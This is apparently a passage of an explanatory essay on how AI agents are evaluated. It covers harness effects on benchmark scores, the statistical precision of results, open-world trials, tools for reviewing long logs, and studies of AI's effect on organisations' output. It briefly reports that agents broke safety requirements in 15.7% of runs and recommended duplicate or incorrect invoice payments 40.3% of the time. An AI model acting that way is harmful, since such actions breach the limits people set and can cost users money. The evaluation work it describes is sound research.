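The designers ran 12 models in five harnesses, for 53,100 runs in total. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of its tasks at $1.01 per run, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 61.4% at 17 cents per run. Changing the harness changed the same model's result by nearly 10 percentage points, about nine times the gap between those two models. So someone choosing between them would learn little from the ranking without knowing which harness each one used.

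Measuring completion alone is not enough, because agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all runs. In one group of tasks, they recommended a duplicate or incorrect invoice payment 40.3% of the time.

The 53,100 runs cover only 90 tasks, so the results are less precise than they look. If each model either always or never succeeded on a given task, a score of 62.5% would have a margin of error of about 10 points as an estimate of its score on other tasks of the same kind. Comparisons between harnesses on the same 90 tasks would be more precise. ShellBench's workspaces are also simulations, which makes them somewhat less realistic but allows the same task to be repeated exactly.

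### The price of realism

Open-world evaluations make the opposite trade-off. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these trials can't rank models reliably, because two runs by one agent may differ more than runs by two different agents. Repeating the trials enough to fix this would usually cost too much.

The conditions of a trial also change over time. An agent that tries to publish an app next year may face different rules at Apple, and it could find an account of the first trial online. A higher success rate might then come from a better model, an easier process or a published solution. The research trial can avoid published solutions by using new, unpublished papers, but the questions vary in difficulty from paper to paper.

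Help from people makes it harder to say what the agent achieved. During the research trial, the organisers repaired a fault in OpenClaw, gave the agents an extra 24 hours and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. The repair restarted the agent's session 14 times in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, since both papers failed in similar ways. But if one had succeeded, readers would have needed to decide how much credit belonged to the organisers.

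Existing human work can also make it hard to tell how much an AI contributed. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Claude to recreate most of Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, for about $1,100. Other programmers replied that the project owed much of its success to existing software and its tests. The agent could use those tests to check its work at every step, but someone building a new product would not have them.

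Expert time is probably the hardest requirement to reduce. The papers' authors helped to frame the questions and set the budgets, then spent days on their reviews. Someone also has to examine the logs, which can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. A hundred million tokens is very roughly 75 million words, which would take 5,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. *Transect* (2026) describes software for exploring such logs. Its developers used it on one run from the CRUX research series to trace how the research unfolded, where the agent used computing power and how its helper agents coordinated. Such tools make the reading feasible, but they can miss things, and the evaluator still has to judge whether the agent's decisions were reasonable.

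### Effects on organisations

Another way to avoid artificial tasks is to study what happens when organisations use AI. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

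This doesn't mean that the models are only a sixth as good at coding as the activity figures suggest. A release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code and fix whatever users complain about. If coding takes up a share s of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding k times faster, the number of releases rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

A rise of 180% corresponds to k = 2.8. If coding took 36% of the time, releases would rise by a factor of 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.30, or 30%. With the same 36%, a model that wrote all the code instantly would raise releases by only 56%. A very large improvement in coding ability could therefore raise a company's output only modestly. The calculation is simplified, since more coding activity may not mean faster progress, and some of the extra code may have been of little use.

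Hong and colleagues suggest another reason why benchmark gains outpace economic effects. Every piece of work in Epoch's October test would have needed revision or been unacceptable, so a person would still have had to check and correct it. A model might improve from 65% to 90% on the rubric and save little time if finding the remaining errors took as long as doing the task. Once the model's work was reliably acceptable, a company could stop checking most of it, and the savings might rise suddenly. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests, which suggests the same kind of extra work.

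Outcomes also depend on things other than the model. Two companies could use the same model and get very different results because only one trained its staff, or because only one had customers who wanted more software. A company could even see no effect because its lawyers had banned the model. The effect on output is the right measure for an employer deciding whether AI is worth paying for. To treat it as evidence of what a model can do, readers also need to know how people used the model and what else limited output.
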